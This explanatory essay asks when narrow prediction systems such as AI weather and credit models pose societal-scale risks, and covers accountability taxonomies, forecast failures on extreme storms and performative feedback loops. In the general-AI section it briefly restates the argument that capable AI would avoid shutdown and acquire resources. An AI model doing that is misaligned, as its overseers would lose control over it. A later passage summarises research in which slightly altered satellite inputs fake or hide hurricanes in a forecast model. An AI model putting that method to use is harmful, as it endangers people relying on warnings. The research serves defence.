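# When does a narrow prediction system become a societal-scale risk?

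## What is a narrow prediction system, and what counts as a societal-scale risk?

A narrow prediction system is a model that estimates one kind of unknown quantity, together with the people, rules and machines that use its output. Weather services, banks, insurers and advertisers all run such systems. Most are useful, and when one fails, the failure usually affects only the people in one place who relied on it that day. A societal-scale risk is a chance of harm that reaches a large part of a society or disables an institution the society depends on. At the extreme, this includes human extinction. Whether a narrow prediction system can pose such a risk depends a good deal on how people use it, and researchers disagree about how much it also depends on the kind of AI behind it.

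### A forecast, an office and a gate

Suppose a river valley has a dam at its head. Every six hours, a computer model uses radar images and gauge readings to estimate the chance that more than 80 millimetres of rain will fall above the dam in the next day. That estimate is the prediction, and the model is the procedure that produces it. An engineer in the flood office compares the prediction with a rule and opens a gate to make room in the reservoir before the storm arrives. The model, engineer, rule and gate together make up the system. Because the model and its prediction don't move any water themselves, only the whole system can cause a flood.

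Suppose that an early release costs the valley $1 million in lost power and drinking water, and that it would prevent an overflow costing $20 million (both figures are invented). If *p* is the forecast chance of heavy rain, leaving the gate shut costs *p* × $20 million on average, so the office should open it whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. Suppose also that the model is well calibrated, meaning that heavy rain follows on one in twenty of the days to which it gives a 5% chance. Nineteen in twenty releases made at that threshold will still prove needless. If a town has grown up below the dam since the office wrote its rule, so that every release now floods houses, the same forecast leads to a worse decision, even though the model is unchanged and still accurate.

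"Narrow" refers to the range of questions a model can answer. The rain model answers only one. In contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) describes the stated goal of the leading AI companies as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". However large or accurate the rain model became, it would still be narrow if it estimated only rain. The distinction is less clear for language models. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, which sounds narrow, but they are general in use because people can put almost any question as text. EU law draws the line by the range of distinct tasks a model can competently perform.

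### How large is "societal"?

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority, as with "other societal-scale risks", and gives nuclear war and pandemics as examples. Its signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement doesn't define "societal-scale risks", but the word "other" implies that extinction from AI is one such risk among several. Most pandemics come nowhere near ending the species, so a risk can be societal-scale without threatening extinction.

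A few weeks later, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) drew the lower boundary of societal-scale risk more carefully. It separates harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, but counts harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough. It also points to a draft by the US standards institute NIST that lists large-scale harm to the financial system or the global supply chain. Such harms matter for forecasts because a narrow tool needs far fewer steps to break a market or a public service than to kill a population.

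Their taxonomy sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Its structure comes from the fault trees used in safety engineering, which start from the failure to avoid and branch on one condition at a time until they cover every case. The taxonomy has six types of risk, and the right-hand column below applies each one to the valley.

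| Type in *TASRA* | Where the harm comes from | The rain forecast as a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single institution is mainly responsible | Twelve dam operators release water on the same night, each within its own rules, and together they flood a city |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The makers did not foresee the reach of their technology | A university's model for one valley becomes a free download, and half the country's flood offices adopt it |
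| 3. Worse than expected | A large, well-meant intervention goes wrong | A national service installs the model everywhere, and it misses a kind of storm absent from its records |
| 4. Wilful indifference | The makers do not care about the side effects | A vendor learns that the model fails in steep valleys and goes on selling it there |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals turn the technology to harm | Extortionists feed in false gauge readings to open the gates |
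| 6. State weaponisation | A state uses it in conflict | An army times a release to drown a crossing |

The tree classifies risks regardless of whether the technology is general. Critch and Russell apply it to AI "or algorithms more broadly", and in one of their fictional stories, employers use a narrow system that predicts whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past convicts lose out on jobs, some of them steal to get by, and police who consult the same algorithm arrest them. No single firm planned the outcome. As a real case of the first type, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. The taxonomy helps a regulator work out who, if anyone, is responsible for a harm, but it doesn't measure how severe the harm is.

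Societal-scale harms fall into three rough grades. The lowest is damage to an institution that a society depends on, such as a power grid, a payments system, or a flood-warning service that people have stopped believing. The next is mass casualties, and the highest is extinction. No agreed death toll separates a local disaster, such as a dam failure that drowns one village, from a societal-scale one, such as the same error at forty dams in one night.

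Harm at one grade can also raise the risk of harm at another. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI systems already in use can do this, without general AI, by shifting power between states, companies and citizens and by degrading the information people rely on. It takes the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for a state of affairs that might not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. War between great powers is the usual example. The paper traces causal pathways but does not quantify them, so it establishes that they exist but leaves open how much they add to the risk. It is hard to construct any pathway from a rain model to extinction, but easier to see how a country with a broken power grid would handle the next pandemic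 badly.

### Sudden harm and slow harm

Two harms of the same grade can develop at very different speeds. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events lead to extinction or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a trigger it would once have survived causes its collapse. She writes about existential catastrophe, but the distinction also applies to harms of lower grades.

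In the valley, the decisive version takes one night, when the forecast is badly wrong, the gates stay shut and the dam fails. The accumulative version takes ten years, and the forecast is excellent for most of them. Because warnings are so reliable, the water company keeps the reservoir fuller. The flood office doesn't replace its older hydrologists when they retire, and the council approves houses on the flood plain. Each decision is defensible at the time. Then the model fails to predict a storm of a size the valley used to handle several times a decade.

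Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis with systems analysis, a method of tracing a disturbance from its source through a network, looking for cascades and feedback loops that amplify it, and checking whether the network has a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, where manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment converge. She leaves locating the critical threshold to other work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) later took up her idea, dividing systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI improves. It cites as related work both her hypothesis and an older scenario that Nick Bostrom calls a "whimper", in which slow evolutionary change erodes human values.

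The sharpest criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario comes from Jedlička (2026), who points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give reasons to expect this resistance to come late, because a gradual harm offers no striking event to attract attention, always has other causes mixed in with it, and can be measured only after choosing a baseline and a duration. They write mainly about chatbots, and they propose mechanisms to investigate without claiming to have measured the harm. Both points seem right about the dam. Valley residents whose cellars flooded after a needless release would complain at the next council meeting, but they probably would not complain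 about a reservoir that is a little fuller every year.

### Four features of the forecast's surroundings

The rain model can become more dangerous even if its code doesn't change. Much of the increase depends on four features of how people use it.

Complexity is the degree to which parts of a system interact in ways its operators did not plan and cannot readily see. A system of one engineer and one gate has few such interactions. If it also includes a power company that sells tomorrow's electricity based on the expected inflow, an irrigation district, and a second dam downstream with its own software, a release for flood safety may leave the power company short of water and the lower dam too full. Kasirzadeh defines a system by its components, their interdependencies and its boundary, and the interdependencies increase fastest as the system grows. Among *n* parts, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2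 pairs that might affect each other, so 4 parts have 6 pairs and 20 parts have 190, which is more than any flood office plans for.

A system's scale is the number of people and decisions that rely on it or on close copies of it. An office with a bad forecast may be able to get pumps from neighbours with better ones, but if three hundred offices share the forecast, they are all wrong on the same night and nobody sends pumps. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that suggests a lunch break in Central Park. One person who follows the advice gets a pleasant walk, but a million people who follow it at once badly overcrowd the park. They conclude that a system should typically act more cautiously the more copies of it are running, but the rain model takes no account of how many dams will act on its forecast.

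Autonomy is the extent to which a prediction leads to action without a person deciding each time. The engineer may read the forecast and decide whether to open the gate, the software may propose an opening and proceed unless she objects within ten minutes, or the model may control the gate directly. If she has not overruled the software in three years, the system is closer to full automation than her job description suggests. A motor that starts when the forecast reaches 5% is highly autonomous in this sense, but it has no more of a goal than a thermostat does.

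Coupling describes how directly a system's output changes other systems, and it is tight when effects spread faster than people can intervene. If released water takes six hours to reach the town, someone has time to phone ahead. If the same forecast feeds an automated electricity market, prices move in seconds, and in a power grid the failure of a single station can cascade to others. Coupling can also be tight without automation, as when a minister reads the forecast on television and shoppers empty the supermarkets within the hour.

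### Does serious danger require generality?

Many people who worry most about AI would consider the dam irrelevant. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The standard argument for that kind of fear, as Kasirzadeh sets it out, is that a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal, and that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. The argument doesn't apply to a rain model, which has no final goal, although researchers dispute whether a system built only to answer questions, an "oracle", would always stay that way.

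In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo was mostly sceptical of the risk from narrow systems. If a narrow system pushed some easily measured quantity, such as a police force's recorded success rate, to a harmful extreme, people would object. To keep going against inventive human opposition, the system would have to anticipate the objections and suppress the evidence. That takes planning over months and reasoning about as broad as a person's, so a system that could do it would no longer be narrow. Ngo also expected powerful narrow tools to help people steer their future, as search engines have, and expected societies to stop uses that were doing unprecedented harm.

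Ngo had aimed part of this at an earlier essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano replied that he had never meant to describe narrow or non-agentic systems, and Ngo said he no longer fully endorsed that part. They also disagreed about steering. Ngo thought Facebook's news feed weakly steered the world towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano answered that it did so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He considered polarisation a by-product and thought that improving the feed would not make it better at producing polarisation. He was more concerned about automated A/B testing, which tries variants on users and keeps whichever scores best, because scaling it up would push the world towards higher scores on the chosen measure.

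This is a good argument about who controls the long-term future, but a weaker one about harm, because a system can cause harm without steering anything. For example, a toaster doesn't steer anything but can start a house fire, and a wiring fault shared by ten million toasters would burn down many houses.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, argues the opposite. It accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, but argues that an expert who wants a new bioweapon needs only a model that is strong in biology, and that large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. If progress stays uneven, it argues, the first societal-scale risks are likely to come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". Its examples fit prediction systems imperfectly, because none involves a forecast that causes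 harm when people use it in good faith. The weapon cases require a malicious person, and the current harms it describes, such as translators losing work and a chatbot flattering vulnerable users, come from language models that perform many tasks.

The two positions partly concern different degrees of harm, and Ngo allowed that narrow AI might worsen misuse or great-power conflict. But they do disagree about infrastructure. Ngo considered whether one AI system might come to run the internet or the electrical grid, so that a single bug could wreak havoc. He thought normal mechanisms would handle this, since the problem is predictable and people already distrust AI. The flash crash partly supports both positions. As Critch and Russell note, people did reverse the damage, but they could do so only after it had happened. Critch and Russell add that reversal might not always be possible as the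 technology becomes more powerful and pervasive.

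## Can a weather forecasting model endanger a society?

Weather forecasts are the simplest to judge because publishing one does not change where a cyclone comes ashore or how strong its winds are. A forecast does affect how many people are in the cyclone's path, so a wrong one can lead to deaths if people rely on it and don't evacuate. But within days anyone can compare the forecast with what happened, and the forecaster can't blame an error on how the public reacted.

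### How an AI model computes the next state of the atmosphere

Every forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere as it is now. Instruments cover the globe unevenly, so a weather service combines their readings with its previous short-range forecast to fill in a regular grid, which meteorologists call an analysis. WeatherNext Cyclones, a hurricane model from the AI company Google DeepMind, starts from analyses by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. Each point has 84 values, with six quantities at each of 13 heights and six more at the surface, for a total of about 87 million numbers across the planet.

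*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes two analyses, one for the present and one from six hours earlier, and predicts the same 84 variables at every point six hours ahead. The program then treats this output as the newest analysis and runs the network again, reaching 15 days after sixty steps. Small random changes to the network at each step lead to a different but plausible future, so repeating the run 50 or 1,000 times gives a set of scenarios, called an ensemble. If hurricane-force wind hits a port in 5 of 50 scenarios, the forecast chance is 10%.

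Most leading AI weather models share a basic step, which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write in essence as

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *NN*(*x*(*t*); θ)

Here *x* is the state of the atmosphere, Δ*t* is usually 6 to 24 hours, *NN* is the neural network and θ represents its adjustable parameters. The formula contains no laws of physics. Training uses about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to adjust θ until the predicted next state is close to the one that followed.

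A physics-based model also starts from an analysis, but it calculates the next state from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. One term, for example, covers the heat that wind carries. If the air gets 1 °C warmer every 100 kilometres upwind, a wind of 36 kilometres an hour raises the temperature at a given spot by 0.36 °C an hour. The calculation works equally well at 20 °C and at a temperature nobody has ever measured there. A neural network learns from examples what usually follows what, and its training doesn't ensure that it works equally well in conditions outside those examples.

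Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one gave useful estimates of the past to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Physics-based models fail badly at this because friction and mixing destroy information that running the equations in reverse cannot recover. The researchers attribute the difference to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns, without the rapid growth of error that the motions cause in a physics-based model. The missing detail seems to improve accuracy on ordinary days, but it also makes good scores on those days weak evidence of how well a network would forecast an extraordinary one.

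### How good the forecasts are in 2026

AI now predicts the paths of cyclones more accurately than physics-based models. Alet and colleagues report that in 2023 and 2024 their model's five-day forecasts missed the storm's centre by 230 kilometres on average, against 370 kilometres for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble was that accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead. The AI model also better predicted rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Forecasts were scored by dividing correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. The AI model's best score was 0.5, which means one miss or false alarm for every correct prediction, while leading operational models stayed just below 0.3.

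The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official American forecasts, began using the model's output during the 2025 season. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model predicted Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification and landfall in Jamaica, which helped the center warn people early. The model now produces 1,000 scenarios per cyclone. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's average track error in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific was smaller than that of every other publicly available model and of the center's own official forecast. Officials hope to warn people five days ahead instead of three, but the center planned to keep using traditional models alongside DeepMind's throughout the season, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National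 Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, outside researchers Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, a related DeepMind model, on the storms of 2025. They confirmed the lead on tracks: FGN forecast location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But its peak winds were too weak, and the ensemble's were more accurate. WeatherNext Cyclones reduces this problem by also training on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. Many other AI models lack such a correction, and people can easily believe a forecast that gets a storm's location right but its strength wrong.

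### Storms outside the training data

Cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a model can predict the worst of them badly and still have an excellent average score. Sun et al. (2025) demonstrated this with a controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one. To simulate such events, the team trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015 with Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. They then tested these versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

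All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. It had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, and a standard test of average accuracy would have missed this failure. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one basin were better at forecasting them there, apparently because they applied what they had learned from other oceans.

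Two AI models forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. They seem to have learned from similar storms elsewhere in the world, which is how *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explains the result. A global model may therefore be able to forecast a storm that is new to a city, but an event without a close match anywhere is harder. Storms of ordinary strength can also be hard to forecast if they behave unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on rare sharp turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

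In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasts on real weather. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they identified the heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017 and collected the later cases that broke them. In 2020 alone they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many of these were the same event in neighbouring cells. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast across all days combined, but the physics forecast was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the models had what the researchers call an "implicit cap" near the most extreme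 value in their training data.

### Why two October studies reached a different verdict

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared how whole ensembles forecast the record heat of 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every scenario in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For two AI ensembles from DeepMind, the figure was 9 to 21%. Some of the difference came from a fault that weather services know how to fix, since a standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

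An invented example shows how the scoring method can reverse a ranking of forecasts. Suppose the local record is 41 °C, and the evidence looks the same on ten mornings. The temperature peaks at 43 °C on five of those days and at 37 °C on the other five. A single physics run gives only one outcome, here 43 °C every time. An AI model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average, 40 °C. A probabilistic model gives each outcome a 50% chance.

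| Forecast | Typical error, all ten days | Typical error, five record days | Brier score for "record falls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 °C every day | 4.2 °C | 0 °C | 0.50 |
| 40 °C every day | 3.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 0.50 |
| 50% chance of 43 °C, 50% of 37 °C | – | – | 0.25 |

The AI average has a smaller typical error (root mean square error) than the physics run over all ten days. The physics run looks perfect on the record days alone, because choosing those days leaves out its five false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, in which a forecaster judged only on disasters scores best by predicting disaster every day. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record falls, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the days. Lower scores are better, and the 50% forecast has the lowest.

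Wessel and colleagues argue that Zhang's team compared two different kinds of forecast, one of an average and one of a single possible future. Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks, including one on cases where both models had forecast a record, and the physics forecast still performed better. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the work on a coarser grid. For temperature, changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking, but for wind, the physics forecast still had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset they used.

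Nobody measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so it matters which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in one standard dataset and 795,818 in another, and only 317,268 appeared in both. They also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles did better again, but 50 to 52% of the station records still exceeded every AI scenario, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of those misses must reflect local conditions that a coarse grid can't represent, but the hottest scenario is still not a reliable upper limit for heatwave planning.

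Van Velthoven and colleagues tested more extreme cases, scoring four AI ensembles at thresholds well beyond the old records. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' heat scores were 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the record and 55 to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, and much of the advantage came from giving low probabilities to records that never happened. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that a model will predict the next disaster. The results for wind were mixed.

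These studies are the better guide to current systems for heat, because weather services issue probabilities and the newer AI models produce them. They don't settle the question for violent storms. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 journal articles and found that physics-based models were still generally better at predicting the strength of very intense events and record-breaking weather. Its search did not cover the two October studies, and almost all the research it found on records had tested single forecasts rather than probabilities.

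### From a missed storm to deaths

The following storm and its figures are invented, but the forecast error is the weak-wind bias that Chalumeau and colleagues measured. On Monday a cyclone is three days away from a port where 60,000 people live on low ground. The AI ensemble predicts the landfall correctly, but in 49 of its 50 scenarios the wind stays below hurricane force. The emergency office orders an evacuation when the chance of hurricane-force wind exceeds 10%. The forecast chance is 2%, so the office does not order one.

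On Wednesday the cyclone crosses unusually warm water, and its wind speed rises by 50 knots in a day. A full evacuation takes 36 hours, but the office gives the order with only 12 left, and a third of the residents get out before the sea floods the low ground. If one in 200 of the 40,000 who stay drowns, 200 people die. A timely order would have moved nine in ten residents and left 6,000 in the flood. At the same rate, 30 of them would have drowned, so the forecast error causes 170 additional deaths.

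In a river delta with 6 million people on low ground, the same proportions give 17,000 extra deaths, so the same model with the same error can cause a local disaster or mass casualties. But a missed forecast can't make the storm worse, so the death toll can't exceed what it would have been with no warning, unless years of good forecasts have encouraged people to settle where they otherwise wouldn't.

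Running more scenarios would only partly help. The smallest nonzero probability the ensemble can show is 2% with 50 scenarios and 0.1% with 1,000. But if the model can't produce a storm of the right strength, none of the 1,000 scenarios will include one.

### What would catch the error

On Monday, a physics-based model might well have shown a stronger storm. Messori and colleagues report that for Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the track but, unlike that model, underestimated the low-level winds. A forecaster who sees 55 knots from one model and 90 from another has a reason to examine the forecast more closely. Alet and colleagues found that their AI model's errors resembled those of physics-based models no more than the physics-based models' errors resembled one another, and often less. A second AI model may be a weaker check, because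 Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to err on the same records.

AI models can also catch extremes that physics-based models miss. Shortly before London's record heat of 19 July 2022, every scenario in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was too cool, while the AI ensembles in Wessel and colleagues' study gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one that occurred. If a weather service closed its physics-based model to save money, it would lose this cross-check, and if many countries relied on the remaining forecast, they would all miss any storm it missed. Most AI models would also lose their starting data, an analysis of current conditions that a physics-based system helps produce.

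New observations limit how long a forecast error can last. By Wednesday, satellites and aircraft would show the wind rising, and the next forecast would start from a stronger storm. In the port, this correction would come too late for two-thirds of the residents but would save some. Without new observations, the office would not detect the hurricane until it arrived, so nobody would leave, and on the same assumptions 300 people would die instead of 200.

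A forecaster who knows that a model tends to underestimate how strong storms will be can act before the observations change, by raising the official wind forecast on Monday or phoning the port to explain why 2% is too low. Google DeepMind refers the public to national weather agencies for official warnings. If the port wired its sirens directly to the ensemble, a 2% chance would not set them off, and no forecaster would be there to question it. But people aren't reliably better than the model, as the NHC's larger track errors in 2026 show. A forecaster who has seen the model do better all summer has good reason to defer to it, and will probably still defer when it is badly wrong.

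Deliberate tampering is harder to detect. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) altered less than 0.1% of the measurements going into GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, which is comparable to interfering with one satellite out of nearly a hundred. The changes produced false forecasts of hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain. They could also hide real events. In one test, the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina no longer reached New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, attempts to detect the altered data succeeded less than 3.1% of the time.

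These were computer experiments on one model, and they caused no evacuations. A second model might start from the same altered analysis, although the altered data may not mislead a physics-based model as much as they mislead GenCast. Independent observations are a better defence against an invented hurricane than a second model, because a satellite or aircraft that the attacker doesn't control would find no storm. A hidden hurricane is more dangerous, because people may lose days of preparation before anyone sees that the storm is off its forecast path. Repeated false alarms would gradually lead people to ignore the warning service.

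### Lives lost and lives saved

Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, or about 14,000 a year. Alet and colleagues measured accuracy and did not estimate how many lives an extra day of warning saves. If it prevented one death in ten, it would save about 1,400 lives a year. A failure like the one in the delta, with 17,000 extra deaths, would cancel that gain if it happened about once every 12 years. That margin is uncomfortable for a service that relies on one model and no longer employs forecasters.

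Keeping the safeguards gives up little of the benefit. When Alet and colleagues added their model to the combination the NHC uses to forecast tracks, the combined forecast improved by 28% on average. For wind speed, the gain was only 6%, and at longer lead times the older combination beat the AI model alone, so the physics-based models still added something the AI lacked. Messori and colleagues likewise found some of the largest and most consistent gains in systems that combine the two approaches. Keeping both mainly costs money for computers and staff.

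People would also die if weather services rejected the AI forecasts. A service that went back to using only ECMWF's ensemble would add 140 kilometres to its average five-day track error, which on many coasts is enough for officials to evacuate the wrong city.

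## What changes when a forecast alters what it forecasts?

A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, but a forecast about shoppers, drivers, voters or hospital patients can change what they do or how other people treat them. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. A performative system can help cause the harm that its makers wanted to foresee. It is also harder to check, because the forecast has already influenced the outcome it is compared with.

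*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that nobody could forecast an economy with statistics and economic theory alone, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the result. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast could still come true. Suppose a forecast of zero turnout at an election would lead 70% of voters to turn out, since each vote would seem decisive, and a forecast of full turnout would lead only 40% to do so. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100%, real turnout starts above it and ends below it, so if turnout responds without sudden jumps, the two must be equal somewhere in between. If turnout falls in a straight line, they are equal at about 54%, so a published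 forecast of 54% would be correct.

The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but gives no method for finding one and no reason to think that publishing it would help.

### How a model shapes its own data

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. If the bank changes its model, it changes who pays the higher rate, and so who defaults.

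In their notation, θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. D(θ) is the distribution of cases (people's characteristics and what happens to them) once that model is in use. A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) scores how wrong the model is about a case *z*. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from D(θ)

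The symbol θ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the cases. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. The bank can check for stability by trying other models on the loans it has already made. To check for optimality, it would need to know how borrowers would have fared under each of the other models, which its records don't show.

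### When retraining settles and when it runs away

Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect data while the current model is in use, replace it with a new model fitted to those data, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function used to fit the model, and β limits how fast that function's gradient can change.

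Sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the cases shift by at most ε units on average. Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can affect the fitted model. When a case changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β. Strong convexity, γ, measures how strongly the loss keeps the best fit from moving. For each unit the parameters change, the slope changes by at least γ.

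If the bank changes its model by one unit, the data shift by at most ε. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the best fit by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the models converge to a stable point. After *k* rounds, the distance to that point is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the original distance.

In an invented example, a website forecasts a town's weekly sales of bottled water, in thousands of bottles. Its error is measured by squared loss, (*z* − θ)², where θ is the forecast and *z* is actual sales. The slope of this loss with respect to θ is 2(θ − *z*), which changes by 2 for each unit of θ or *z*, so γ and β are both 2 and the threshold is ε = 1. The town buys 10 without a forecast, but worried shoppers stock up when they see one, which raises average sales to 10 + εθ. Each week the website uses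 the latest average as its next forecast.

| Forecast | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| In the long run | 20 | Keeps growing |

With ε at 0.5, the forecast and sales both settle at 20. The forecast is then exactly right on average, although half of the sales happen only because of it. With ε at 1.2, both grow until the shops run out of water. (The only forecast that would reproduce itself is −50, and retraining moves away from it.) The first forecast fits past sales perfectly in both cases, so no test on past sales could have distinguished the harmless version from the runaway one.

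ε depends on how many readers the website has and how they react, not on its code. If 10,000 readers produce an ε of 0.5 and new readers react as the old ones did, 24,000 readers produce an ε of 1.2. A forecast that was safe when few people followed it can start a run on the shops once enough people do. In financial markets, similar feedback can spread from one firm to the next through falling prices and forced sales.

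Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing. Later work has found other ways to reach stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn from a stream of data converge to stability if their average shortfall, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. If convergence is that common, the quality of the resulting model matters a good deal.

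### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ even in a very simple case. The same arithmetic applies to borrowers. Suppose 60% of a group would repay at the standard interest rate, and that for each percentage point the bank's forecast exceeds 50%, the group gets better terms and repayment rises by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 62.5%, because 62.5% then repay. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is 66.7%, although only 63.3% then repay. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, which only fits the model to the data as they are.

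The gap in that example is small, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In a simple numerical version, the loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2, the model θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the data *z* always equal 0.75θ. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², so the best models are 1 and −1, and the worst is 0, the only stable model.

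Suppose a company starts with the best model, θ = 1. The data are then 0.75, and on those data a model of 0.75 would have a loss of −0.28 instead of −0.25, so the company switches. The data then move to 0.56, and the real loss is −0.14, which is worse than before. The same thing happens at every retraining until the model reaches 0. Each change looked like an improvement when the company made it, and at 0 no other model does better on the current data. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and find them convincing.

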